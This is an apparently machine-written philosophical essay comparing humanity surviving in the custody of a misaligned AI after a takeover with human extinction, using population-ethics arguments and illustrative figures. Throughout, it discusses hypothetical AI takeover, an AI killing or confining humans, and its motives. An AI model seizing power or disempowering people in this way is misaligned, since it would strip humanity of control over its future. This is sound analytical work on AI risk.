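# Survival under AI custody compared with human extinction: person-affecting and impersonal views

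## Survival without control, extinction, and two ways of counting value

An AI takeover, in which artificial systems whose aims conflict with those of their makers seize power over the whole world, could leave humans alive under AI custody. Most discussion of AI catastrophe centres on the other possible result, human extinction. Writers often call both outcomes "existential catastrophes" because in both humanity loses the future it might have had. How much better survival would be than extinction is a question for population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Custody may preserve much of what was at stake if only people now alive count, but almost nothing if every life that could ever exist counts equally.

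### Takeover and its outcomes

A misaligned AI pursues aims that seriously conflict with its developers' intentions. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. This definition excludes cases where a human group uses AI to rule everyone else, and cases where AIs acquire their power through bargains with humans that they largely keep.

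Extinction here means that the takeover leads to the death of every human. Custody, short for custodial survival, means that humans survive at the discretion of a misaligned AI that holds effectively all power, and permanently lack control of their future. Control means that humans build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and keep a decisive say over the future.

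Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, which helps clarify what people lose under custody. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, whether or not they use it. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species has no influence over where civilisation goes. Custody involves disenfranchisement by definition, and almost certainly domination, since the AI could do as it liked with the people in its keeping, but it need not involve incapacitation. Bales remarks that extinction plausibly disenfranchises humanity too, because people who do not exist generally have no influence. Both outcomes therefore involve a loss of control, so the difference between them must lie in the lives that people do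 or do not get to live.

Some cases are hard to classify as either custody or extinction. Redwood Research counts a person whose brain the AI scans and runs as software as a survivor if that person agrees to it, or would agree on reflection. It counts a person as dead if the AI rewires them without consent into someone with wildly different preferences. By that rule, a population re-engineered without consent to adore its keeper would be dead rather than in custody. A takeover might also kill half of humanity and keep the rest, which would count as custody for the species even though half its members died.

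Predicting extinction requires more explanation than predicting loss of power. People live across the globe in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to show why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. An argument that humans would lose power doesn't explain why all four would fail.

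### The low cost of sparing humans

The main disputants agree that people would die if an AI held all power and had no reason to keep them alive. Redwood Research expects the deaths to come mostly as a by-product of industrial expansion, as the AI boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for material. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans, having just built one superintelligence, might build another, and that removing them is easier than guarding against them forever.

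But sparing humans seems to require only a tiny share of the AI's resources. Redwood Research estimates that working around living people would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach. Keeping people only as software might take closer to a trillionth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already given the same range in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He added that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and that people would willingly spend far more than that on many things they hardly care about. A very slight motive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare humans. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that training on human writing might leave the AI with some regard for human beings. Alternatively,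 aliens whom the AI expected to meet might compensate it for keeping humans alive.

Those who expect extinction agree that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but they deny that an AI would want to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts the share of the Sun's output that falls on Earth at about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which is within Christiano's range. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones, which anyone could keep at home but almost nobody does. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, and an AI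 would leave them that power only if it wanted the result more than anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. Soares thinks that giving an AI even a little care of the right kind is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

An AI that cares slightly about human survival may not give up even a small share of its resources for it, a point that commenters on Redwood Research's notes argued over in *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*. Suppose an AI values all the resources within its reach at 1 and human survival at some small number *k*. It spares humans only if *k* exceeds the fraction of those resources that sparing them would take. If that fraction is a billionth, an AI whose *k* is a trillionth kills humans even though it would otherwise prefer that they live. Even an AI that cared enough to give up the resources might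 kill humans if it were racing other AIs for resources, or if mass killing made the takeover more likely to succeed.

None of this can be tested yet because no superintelligence exists, and the more careful statements on each side allow that the other could be right. Redwood Research guesses that about one takeover in four would end in extinction. Soares says he is not highly confident that humans would be denied a small future somewhere, such as in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He gives as his reason for not looking further into the question that it "doesn’t much matter relative to the issue of securing the cosmic endowment", meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could one day use. Another participant in the same discussion replied that most people care a lot more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed. Their disagreement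 at that point was about value, which no forecast of AI behaviour could settle.

### Impersonal and person-affecting views

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life as a whole goes for them. A life worth living has welfare above zero, and a life of uncompensated pain has welfare below zero. An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse, and most axiologies in the literature rank them by the welfare of the people in each outcome. An axiology is only part of a morality. Greaves argues in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that someone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results still needs a view about which results are better.

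On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. Suppose a couple has a child who lives happily, and nobody else's life goes better or worse as a result. On the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the world is better by the amount of the child's welfare.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. If a couple has a happy child, the birth does not make the world better on this view, because no child would have missed out had they stayed childless. The philosopher Jan Narveson described the attitude as being in favour of "making people happy" but "neutral about making happy people". *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, traces the usual form of the view to two premises. The first is that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for someone.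 The second is that a person's welfare in an outcome where they exist cannot be compared with their welfare in one where they do not. Together they imply that bringing a person into existence cannot, in itself, make an outcome better.

Extinction through takeover kills everyone alive and prevents all later births. Both person-affecting and impersonal views count the deaths as a loss if the victims would have had good lives. The total view also counts the missing births as a loss, and a vastly larger one, but the standard person-affecting view does not. Impersonal views differ on whether to add welfare up, average it, or count only the part above some critical level. Person-affecting views differ on whose interests matter. Presentism counts only the interests of people alive at the time of the choice, while necessitarianism counts only those of people who will exist whatever the choice.

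### The share of the gap

Theories this different do not share a unit. Placing custody on a common scale takes a ratio, the share of the gap:

s = (value of custody − value of extinction) / (value of control − value of extinction)

The ratio s was made for this comparison and is not a standard quantity in population ethics. It is 0 if custody is as bad as extinction, 1 if custody is as good as control, below 0 if custody is worse than extinction, and above 1 if custody is better than control. If a theory values extinction at 10, custody at 40 and control at 110, then s is (40 − 10)/(110 − 10), or 0.3. When s is between 0 and 1, anyone who ranks gambles by their expected value will consider certain custody as good as a gamble with probability s of control and probability 1 − s of extinction.

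Shifting or stretching a theory's scale does not change s. Doubling the three values and adding 5 gives 25, 85 and 225, so s is 60/200, which is still 0.3. Likewise, a temperature rise that is three times another in Celsius is also three times the other in Fahrenheit. This freedom to shift applies only to the value of whole outcomes, not to the welfare of each life. Subtracting 40 points from every life under custody and control is a real change on the total view, because the outcomes contain different numbers of people and so lose different amounts. For the same reason, as Greaves notes, the total view is well defined only once the zero of the welfare scale is fixed.

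The ratio s requires cardinal values, meaning values for which it makes sense to call one difference twice another. Squaring 10, 40 and 110 keeps their order but changes s from 0.3 to 0.125, so a theory that only ranks the outcomes does not determine s. Greaves also describes theories on which two outcomes are incomparable whenever they contain different people. Custody, extinction and control contain different people, so those theories provide no values for the formula. The ratio is also undefined if control and extinction have equal value, because the denominator is then zero. Where s is defined, it measures only proportion. It can be 0.3 on two theories even if the gap between control and extinction is a hundred units on one and trillions on the other.

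### The illustrative numbers

The figures in the table are assumptions. They keep the arithmetic easy and make the theories comparable, and they are not forecasts.

| | Extinction | Custody | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past lives, at welfare 20 each | 120 billion | 120 billion | 120 billion |
| People alive at the takeover or its alternative | 8 billion, all killed | 8 billion, with 40 years left each | 8 billion, with 40 years left each |
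| Total lives from then on | none after the killing | about 10^17 | 10^30 |
| Welfare per life from then on | none | 50 | 90 |

Only the count of past lives is based on research. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, including the 8 billion now alive. The World Economic Forum's *This is how many humans have ever existed, according to researchers* (2022) reports that 109 billion have lived and died, so the figure of 120 billion is about a tenth higher than the number of dead. An article in Scientific American, also titled *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, calls the 117 billion figure far too small. Even with a tenfold error, past lives would be roughly a hundred-thousandth of the lives under custody. The table includes past lives because a view that averages welfare over everyone who ever lives has to include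 the dead.

The custody figure is based on the AI keeping a steady population of 8 billion for a billion years, which gives 8 × 10^18 years of human life, or 10^17 lives of 80 years each. It also rests on the generous assumption that the takeover kills nobody. The 10^30 lives under control represent a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth, with ten trillion times as many people in total as under custody. The table includes only human lives, not any welfare that the AI's own minds might have.

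Zero on the welfare scale marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. At 50, life under custody is well worth living, and much better than the average life of the past. Real custody might not be this good. Redwood Research notes that some outcomes for people who survive a takeover could be as bad as death or worse. If welfare under custody were negative instead of 50, custody would rank below extinction on the total view, and every extra year of it would make the outcome worse.

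## Where custody falls in Parfit's comparison of peace, 99 percent death and extinction

The best-known argument that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe some people survive comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is better than the 99% war, and the 99% war is better than extinction. Parfit asks which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99% war. Warren (2019) reports that researchers have since tested this guess on the public. Parfit himself believed that the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

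His reason is the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, but the survivors could continue that history. Extinction would kill the other 80 million as well and prevent all later generations from existing.

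The ratio *s* can express the same disagreement if the 99% war replaces custody in the formula and peace replaces control. The loss from war to extinction is greater than the loss from peace to war when *s* is above one half, and smaller when *s* is below it. If only deaths count, *s* is 0.08/8, or 0.01, which fits the ranking Parfit expected from most people. If only future lives count and the survivors recover fully, *s* is close to 1.

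### Survival without recovery

Parfit doesn't say outright that the survivors rebuild, but he describes the years at stake as years of "civilized human history", which assumes that they do. Thorstad states this assumption when he retells the example in *High Risk, Low Reward*, writing that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". So in the 99% war, a few people survive and humanity recovers everything it had lost. Under custody, people survive, perhaps all of them, but they never recover control.

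The table applies both ways of counting to Parfit's war and to several versions of custody, using the illustrative numbers and treating peace as control. The column for future lives shows only the number of people, not how well they live.

| Outcome | *s* if only killings count | *s* if only future lives count |
|---|---|---|
| 99% war, then full recovery | 0.01 | about 1 |
| Custody in which the AI kills nobody | 1 | 10^-13 |
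| AI kills 99% and keeps 80 million people | 0.01 | 10^-15 |
| AI keeps a thousand people in a space station | about 10^-7 | about 10^-20 |
| AI kills nobody and returns control after 300 years | 1 | about 1 |
| AI kills nobody for 300 years, then kills all 8 billion | 0 | about 10^-20 |

Custody without killing causes no more deaths than peace, but it loses nearly as many future lives as extinction. Parfit's war does the reverse, killing 99 percent of people but allowing a recovery. If the AI kills 99 percent and keeps the rest, the outcome has the death toll of Parfit's war without the recovery that made the war so much better than extinction. The thousand people in the station keep the species alive, which might matter a great deal to someone who values the species itself, but they hardly change the number of deaths or future lives.

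How custody ends matters far more than when. A return of control after 300 years would leave almost all of the future intact, provided that the AI also gave back the resources it had taken. Strictly, this would not be custody, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose any realistic means of restoring their influence. The return of control also would not guarantee a good future. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticises the similar assumption that a civilisation has overcome the main difficulty once it regains its technology after an ordinary catastrophe. If the AI instead kills everyone after 300 years, the people alive at the takeover will have lived out their lives, but 8 billion others will be killed. Someone who cares only about people now alive would change the 0 in the last row to 1.

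Custody has tiny numbers for future lives in the table, and so looks close to extinction, because it is compared with a humanity that keeps control and settles space. Parfit's billion years are years on Earth, and so are those of the illustrative custody. Compared with a free humanity of the same size that never left Earth, custody would lose no future lives. In a later book, quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Parfit also imagines our descendants spreading through the galaxy.

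Beard and Kaczmarek also change the 99% war so that the survivors never recover. They huddle in tribes through a winter lasting centuries, and their descendants live on for millions of years in a ruined world, with lives barely worth living. In this version, the difference between peace and the war is greater than the difference between the war and extinction. The reasoning draws on Parfit's late papers, in which no amount of lesser welfare makes up for losing the best things in life, such as the best kinds of creative work and the best relationships. But the result doesn't require so strong a claim. On the total view, a ruined world with as many people as the free one, at welfare 1 instead of 90, would keep only about 1% of the future's value. Life under the illustrative custody, at welfare 50, is much better than this, so any argument that custody is nearly as bad as extinction has to rest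 on fewer lives or the loss of particular goods, not on misery.

The Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red or dead" is a closer precedent. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) argues that it is considerably more important that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet domination. This amounts to giving domination a ratio above one half. He replies to people who would rather die than live unfree that they could still choose death under domination, whereas a nuclear war would override the wishes of everyone who preferred to live.

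Both arguments weaken when the ruler is an AI. The Soviet rulers were human, and later generations could hope to outlast their rule, as they did. But custody is permanent by definition, and an AI that wanted to keep its humans might also refuse to let them die. McMahan's argument still applies to the extent that it depends on there being people whose lives under domination are worth living.

### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths

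On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. The empty world afterwards makes it no worse, since nobody is there to suffer from it. On a further-loss view, extinction is bad because of the deaths and also because of what it prevents, which might be happy lives, scientific discoveries or the continuation of humanity. Parfit's ranking requires a further loss, because the 99% war already includes almost all the deaths.

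Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches an equivalence view through contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: future people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, living people would suffer or die, and they would undergo psychological trauma. On her account, only the last two count. Custody that spared everyone would avoid the deaths, though the takeover could still be traumatic. Contractualism is a theory about which acts are wrong, so it provides no values from which to calculate *s*.

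An equivalence view that does rank outcomes will rank custody without killing close to control, and worse only by whatever harm captivity does to the people in it. The size of that harm is an open question. Someone can hold that extinction is bad only because of the deaths and still think it terrible for people to live without any say in their future. The non-identity problem raises a separate question, which is whether captivity can harm people who would never have been born without it.

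The two kinds of view differ most over an AI that keeps everyone comfortable but allows no births. Humanity would die out in about a century, though the AI would kill no one. On an equivalence view, the only loss would be to people who wanted children or who found it distressing to be among the last. On a further-loss view, this would be almost as bad as the AI killing everyone at the start.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) points out a difficulty for the view that extinction would be bad only because of the deaths involved. Billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and prematurely. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. A defender of this equivalence view can reply that a takeover that killed everyone at once would take about 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people,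 which is a vast loss whether or not anyone comes after them. That reply explains why extinction would be terrible, but not why it would be much worse than killing 99% of people.

Further-loss views disagree about what is lost, so only some of them put custody close to extinction. On views that count future lives, custody preserves very little of what control would bring. Fanciullo describes the philosopher Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as great works of art or wonders of nature are, and that the right response is to make sure it survives, which custody does. Mogensen adds that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by its likeness to people today. By that test, custody could be better than control, giving an *s* above 1, if the AI kept humans much as they are while free humans redesigned themselves beyond recognition. Mogensen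 thinks this kind of conservatism supports human survival less strongly than its defenders have claimed.

Others care mainly about which values shape the future. On that view, as Mogensen explains, our descendants could have alien bodies and minds, as long as they came to be that way for the right reasons. A takeover by a successor with values of its own would be bad. Custody and extinction are then almost equally bad, apart from the deaths, because the AI's values shape the future in both cases. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) likewise gives most weight to the general path along which our descendants develop, and survival alone does not secure a good one.

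The badness of extinction also depends on what would have happened instead. Mogensen borrows an example from McMahan in which a young person steps in front of a bus and is killed. If the crash had not killed her, she might have lived only a few more weeks with terrible injuries, and her death seems a small loss compared with those weeks. McMahan therefore compares her death with the life she would have had if the bus had never come. The equivalent for an AI takeover is to compare extinction with a world in which no takeover happened. That comparison is right for judging the whole disaster, but it includes the loss of control in the harm of extinction, and custody would have brought that loss too. Comparing extinction with custody shows how much harm the killing adds.

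Some philosophers think it would be better if there were no people. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a net harm, and others, including Paul Taylor and Todd May, point to what humans do to other animals. Most people who hold such views oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about. For Benatar, custody would be worse than a peaceful dying-out because it would keep adding people, though control would add far more. If the harm of those births outweighs the killing, control and custody both rank below extinction. The ratio's numerator and denominator are then both negative, and a small positive *s* means that custody is a little worse than extinction and control much worse. For someone worried about animals, the ranking would depend on how the AI treated them, since humans in custody would no longer decide that. One argument for preferring extinction is that adding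 a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Since future generations would include some miserable people, it would be better to have no future generations. Mogensen rejects this argument because it works only if something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad, which people who accept its starting idea have independent reasons to deny.

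### How much weight the future needs

Parfit's ranking does not require the total view, since he says that two very different groups would accept it. Classical utilitarians would object that extinction vastly reduces the possible sum of happiness. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. They would consider extinction extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries.

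Someone who counts future lives can give each one very little weight and still accept Parfit's ranking. If the death of a person now alive counts as 1 and the loss of a future life counts as *w*, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 7.92 billion. The difference between the war and extinction is 0.08 billion plus *w* times the number of future lives. With 10^17 future lives, as many as in the illustrative custody, the second difference is larger if *w* exceeds about 8 × 10^-8, which is less than a ten-millionth of the weight of a present death.

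Any such sum still grows without limit as more people are added. Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, observes that if extinction is so bad because of the lives it prevents, this appears to imply the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He tries to avoid this conclusion by giving good lives priority over any number of mediocre ones. Some people would give no weight to creating happy lives, and it isn't clear that they are mistaken. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, examines McMahan's explanation of why extinction seems the worst outcome. Roberts accepts three of its points but argues that a fourth, critical one still needs to be established.

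A view without an unlimited sum can also support Parfit. Suppose someone thinks that a future for humanity is a single great good, worth as much as preventing 80 billion deaths, however many people that future contains. The difference between the 99% war and extinction is then equivalent to 80.08 billion deaths, about ten times the difference between peace and the war. Where this person places custody depends on what makes the future good. If human life only has to continue, custody without killing preserves all the value and *s* is 1. If the good lies in what a free civilisation would achieve, and custody prevents all of it, *s* is 8/88, or about 0.09.

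Judged by Sidgwick's ideal goods, custody would probably fall somewhere in between. People in custody could still paint and compose, perhaps better than anyone before them. They could also study science, although an AI far ahead of them might make every discovery first. A wholly just worldwide community seems unattainable, because even if people treated one another justly, they would still live under a power they had never accepted and could not remove.

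## The total view: why custody looks nearly as bad as extinction

The total view values an outcome by adding up everyone's lifetime welfare:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here *n* is the number of people who ever live and each *w* is one person's welfare. A life at welfare 50 adds 50 to the sum whether the person is alive now or born in a million years.

With the illustrative numbers, past lives add the same 2.4 × 10^12 to all three outcomes, so they cancel out of the ratio. After the takeover, extinction adds nothing. Custody adds 10^17 lives at welfare 50, or 5 × 10^18, and control adds 10^30 lives at welfare 90, or 9 × 10^31.

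s = (5 × 10^18) / (9 × 10^31) ≈ 5.6 × 10^-14

The 8 billion people alive at the takeover hardly affect this result. Each has half a life left, worth 25 at custody's level of welfare. Together that is 2 × 10^11, or one part in 25 million of the value of custody. On the total view, an AI that killed everyone and then raised a new population from stored embryos would do almost exactly as well as one that killed nobody, if it kept the new population for the same billion years.

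Improving life under custody changes little either. Raising welfare from 50 to 90, the level of free people, raises *s* only to 10^-13. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to control adds 9 × 10^29, which is 180 billion times the value of custody at a welfare of 50.

Suppose developers could train an AI to keep humans alive if it took over, when it would otherwise have killed them. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the training is worth 5 × 10^17. But if the training also lowered the chance of control by more than about one in 180 trillion, it would be a mistake on the total view. Nobody can estimate side effects that precisely, so in practice someone who held the total view would judge the training almost entirely by a guess about whether it made takeover more or less likely.

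### Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and every second of delay would lose more than 10^13 lives.

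The number is far larger if computers can run simulated people. Bostrom assumes that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that 10^17 are enough to simulate a human brain. The supercluster could then run 10^38 people at once, and each second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives. Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated an even larger loss of 10^46 lives per century, but Bostrom thinks this figure is unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy.

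The illustrative 10^30 lives under control are what the biological version of the supercluster would hold over a billion years. At that rate, the supercluster would produce as many lives in less than three hours as custody does in a billion years. With simulated people, control would contain 10^45 lives over the same period, and *s* would fall to about 6 × 10^-29.

Bostrom concludes from such figures that reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by perhaps a few decades. If the settled era lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers custody as well as extinction.

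Bostrom argues that the conclusion also holds for non-utilitarians who value relationships, noble character or beauty, as long as they don't value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes later. Even a partly aggregative view supports the conclusion if a significant part of the good adds up in this way.

Bostrom modifies the conclusion for a person-affecting utilitarian, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive today. Bostrom considers this loss comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and so very important but not overriding. But he thinks it would be overconfident to assume less than about a 1% chance that some of these people will live long enough to benefit, given how often technological forecasts fail.

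How much present people would gain depends on whether extra resources keep improving a person's life. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but advanced technology might turn resources into billions of years of experience with a greatly expanded mind. Even a 1% chance of such a life would have enormous expected value. The person-affecting utilitarian must then weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives, whereas the total utilitarian should always choose safety. AI custody would preserve much of what this person-affecting utilitarian cares about if the AI gave present people such lives.

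### How far free humanity spreads

*s* is tiny only if free people settle much more than one planet. If they stayed on Earth, 8 billion at a time for the same billion years, *s* would be 50/90, or about 0.56. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects published estimates of 10^27 future lives if humanity fills the solar system and 10^36 if it fills the Milky Way. If free people lived that many lives, *s* would be about 6 × 10^-11 and 6 × 10^-20, respectively.

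The value of custody also depends on how much space the AI gives humans. If it gave them the whole solar system and kept the rest, custody would contain 10^27 lives. Measured against the illustrative control, *s* would then be about 0.0006, which is ten billion times higher than for custody on Earth but still close to extinction.

### Value that levels off

A view is linear in resources if doubling the resources doubles the value they can produce, and bounded if value can never exceed some maximum. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) compares the two views on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. This scale is the same as *s*, except that the best feasible future replaces control. In an illustrative table, a "common-sense utopia" confined to our solar system gets 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a bounded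 one.

A simple formula shows how an upper bound on value affects the value of custody. Let *W* be total welfare after the takeover, and let the value of the outcome be W/(W + K). This value approaches 1 as *W* grows, and is one half when *W* equals *K*.

| *K* | Value of custody | Value of control | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 0.5 | nearly 1 | 0.5 |
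| 10^25 | 5 × 10^-7 | nearly 1 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 10^40 | 5 × 10^-22 | 9 × 10^-9 | 5.6 × 10^-14 |

Custody is nearly as good as control only if value levels off early, at about the scale of one inhabited planet. Such a bound is attractive mainly because it avoids extreme gambles. Without one, the total view prefers a one-in-ten-trillion chance of control, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed billion years of good lives under custody. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar choice, between a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a guaranteed common-sense utopia, as a reason why linear views can seem fanatical.

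They still doubt that a bound helps. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity probably makes only a tiny difference to the total, because the universe is so large that it is likely to contain many other civilisations. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so *s* returns to its linear value. Bounding the difference that humanity makes would avoid this, but such a view can prefer one option even when another is at least as likely to reach every possible level of value in the universe and more likely to reach some.

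A bounded view also needs a rule for counting suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more natural to bound the value of good and bad things separately. Suppose that one star system's worth of good things achieves at least half the maximum, and that bad things count equally. A civilisation across 10^22 stars then loses more than half the achievable value if one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bad things. Custody on a single planet has less room for misery, so *s* could exceed 1. The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound. Under that rule, one extra utopia around a single star can change a future spanning millions of galaxies from as bad as extinction to mostly great.

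Free humanity might also waste much of what it controls. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of the best feasible future. If human control produced only 5% of the welfare in the illustrative figures, *s* would rise twentyfold, to about 10^-12.

### Discounting later lives

Economists often give future benefits less weight, partly because those benefits might never arrive and partly from pure time preference, the idea that later welfare matters less simply because it is later. The total view rejects pure time preference. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, 10^30 lives beginning ten thousand years from now would together count for less than a trillionth of one present life.

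If free humanity stayed at 8 billion for the first few thousand years, such a discount would bring *s* to about 0.56, the same as if nobody ever left Earth. People now alive would account for nearly a third of the discounted value of custody, instead of one part in 25 million. Fast expansion would undo most of this effect. Thorstad reports an estimate that the solar system could support 10^19 lives per century. If free people reached that number within a hundred years, *s* would be about 10^-9 even with the discount. Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, but over the time needed to cross a supercluster, it survives only if the rate is extremely low or falls over time.

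### Extinction risk that never goes away

The expected value of a free future also shrinks if humanity may die out later. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad models a future with a constant extinction probability *r* per century. If each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then adds a twentieth of a century's value, so small changes in risk no longer outweigh everything else.

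Thorstad also lets value grow, so that the *N*th century is worth *N*² or *N*³ times as much as the first. Cubic growth fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions. The table applies these models to control, starting from 8 billion free people at welfare 90. Under custody, the population stays constant, at welfare 50. In one column, it faces the same risk as free humanity, and in the other, the AI keeps it safe for the full billion years.

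| Growth of value under control | Risk per century | *s* if custody has the same risk | *s* if custody is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.56 | 1.4 million |
| None | 0.1% | 0.56 | 5,600 |
| Quadratic | 20% | 0.012 | 31,000 |
| Quadratic | 0.1% | 3 × 10^-7 | 0.003 |
| Cubic | 20% | 0.0009 | 2,300 |
| Cubic | 0.1% | 9 × 10^-11 | 9 × 10^-7 |

If free people remain in great danger and the AI reliably protects the people in its custody, the total view ranks custody far above control, because custody preserves many more lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues against Thorstad that humanity could achieve immense value before it ends, even if the risk never falls close to zero. The cubic-growth rows support this only when the risk is already low.

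People who think that the risk is high now and the future is vast usually expect the danger to pass within a few centuries, a view called the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad finds three arguments for it inconclusive, but sets aside the argument that advanced AI would end the danger. One reader objected, in a discussion of a summary by Harris, that this argument is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. It also matters most here, because if humans keep control, they have superintelligence and a decisive say over its use. Even if they faced a 20% risk in each of 50 centuries before reaching safety, *s* would rise only to about 4 × 10^-9.

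The assumption that custody lasts a billion years is also generous. For custody to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk of its ending must stay below about two in a million per century. An AI with a 0.1% chance per century of abandoning or losing its humans would keep about 10^13 lives on average, which lowers *s* to 6 × 10^-18 if control still contains 10^30 lives.

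### Populations that do not recover

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that every good life adds the same value but question the demography behind Parfit's comparison. They assume that governments care only about people now alive and have already spent money on each risk until another dollar would protect present lives equally well whichever risk it went to. The best use of further money then depends on the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction and lower for a catastrophe from which the population recovers.

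In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so it recovers from a disaster because survivors have more resources each and have more children. But if social norms decide family size, a population cut by half stays half as large as it would have been. In the Barro–Becker model, where parents weigh children against consumption, survivors of a large disaster may have fewer children because higher wages mean they lose more income when they take time off work. Alexandrie and Eden's calibration suggests that population losses above about 13% grow over time, though they caution against relying on it. In economic models generally, a war that destroyed half the people and half the capital would leave wages and family size unchanged, so the loss would be permanent.

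Parfit's 99% war has an *s* of about 1 for future lives because the survivors recover fully. If the population stayed 99% smaller forever, *s* would be 0.01. Preventing extinction might not be the most cost-effective way to add future lives. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that $100 spent on malaria nets and matching capital could add 2.75 × 10^11 future lives, about a thousand times as many as a published estimate for biosecurity. They do not consider this figure reliable because it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely.

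Applied to AI, their ratio favours preventing takeovers that spare most people. If an AI killed 10% of humanity and kept the rest in custody, it would destroy nearly all future lives and a tenth of present ones, so the ratio would be about 10. Governments that cared only about present lives would have neglected this risk, so further spending to prevent it would do ten times as much good as further spending to prevent extinction. The method breaks down when the AI kills nobody, because such governments would then spend nothing on the risk.

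Free people might also choose to have few children. Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If a future under human control contained 30 billion lives while the AI maintained 8 billion people for a billion years, *s* would be nearly two million. But the projection extends current trends, and Alexandrie and Eden note that human cloning or copying minds into computers could change reproduction entirely.

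### A tiny share of an enormous total

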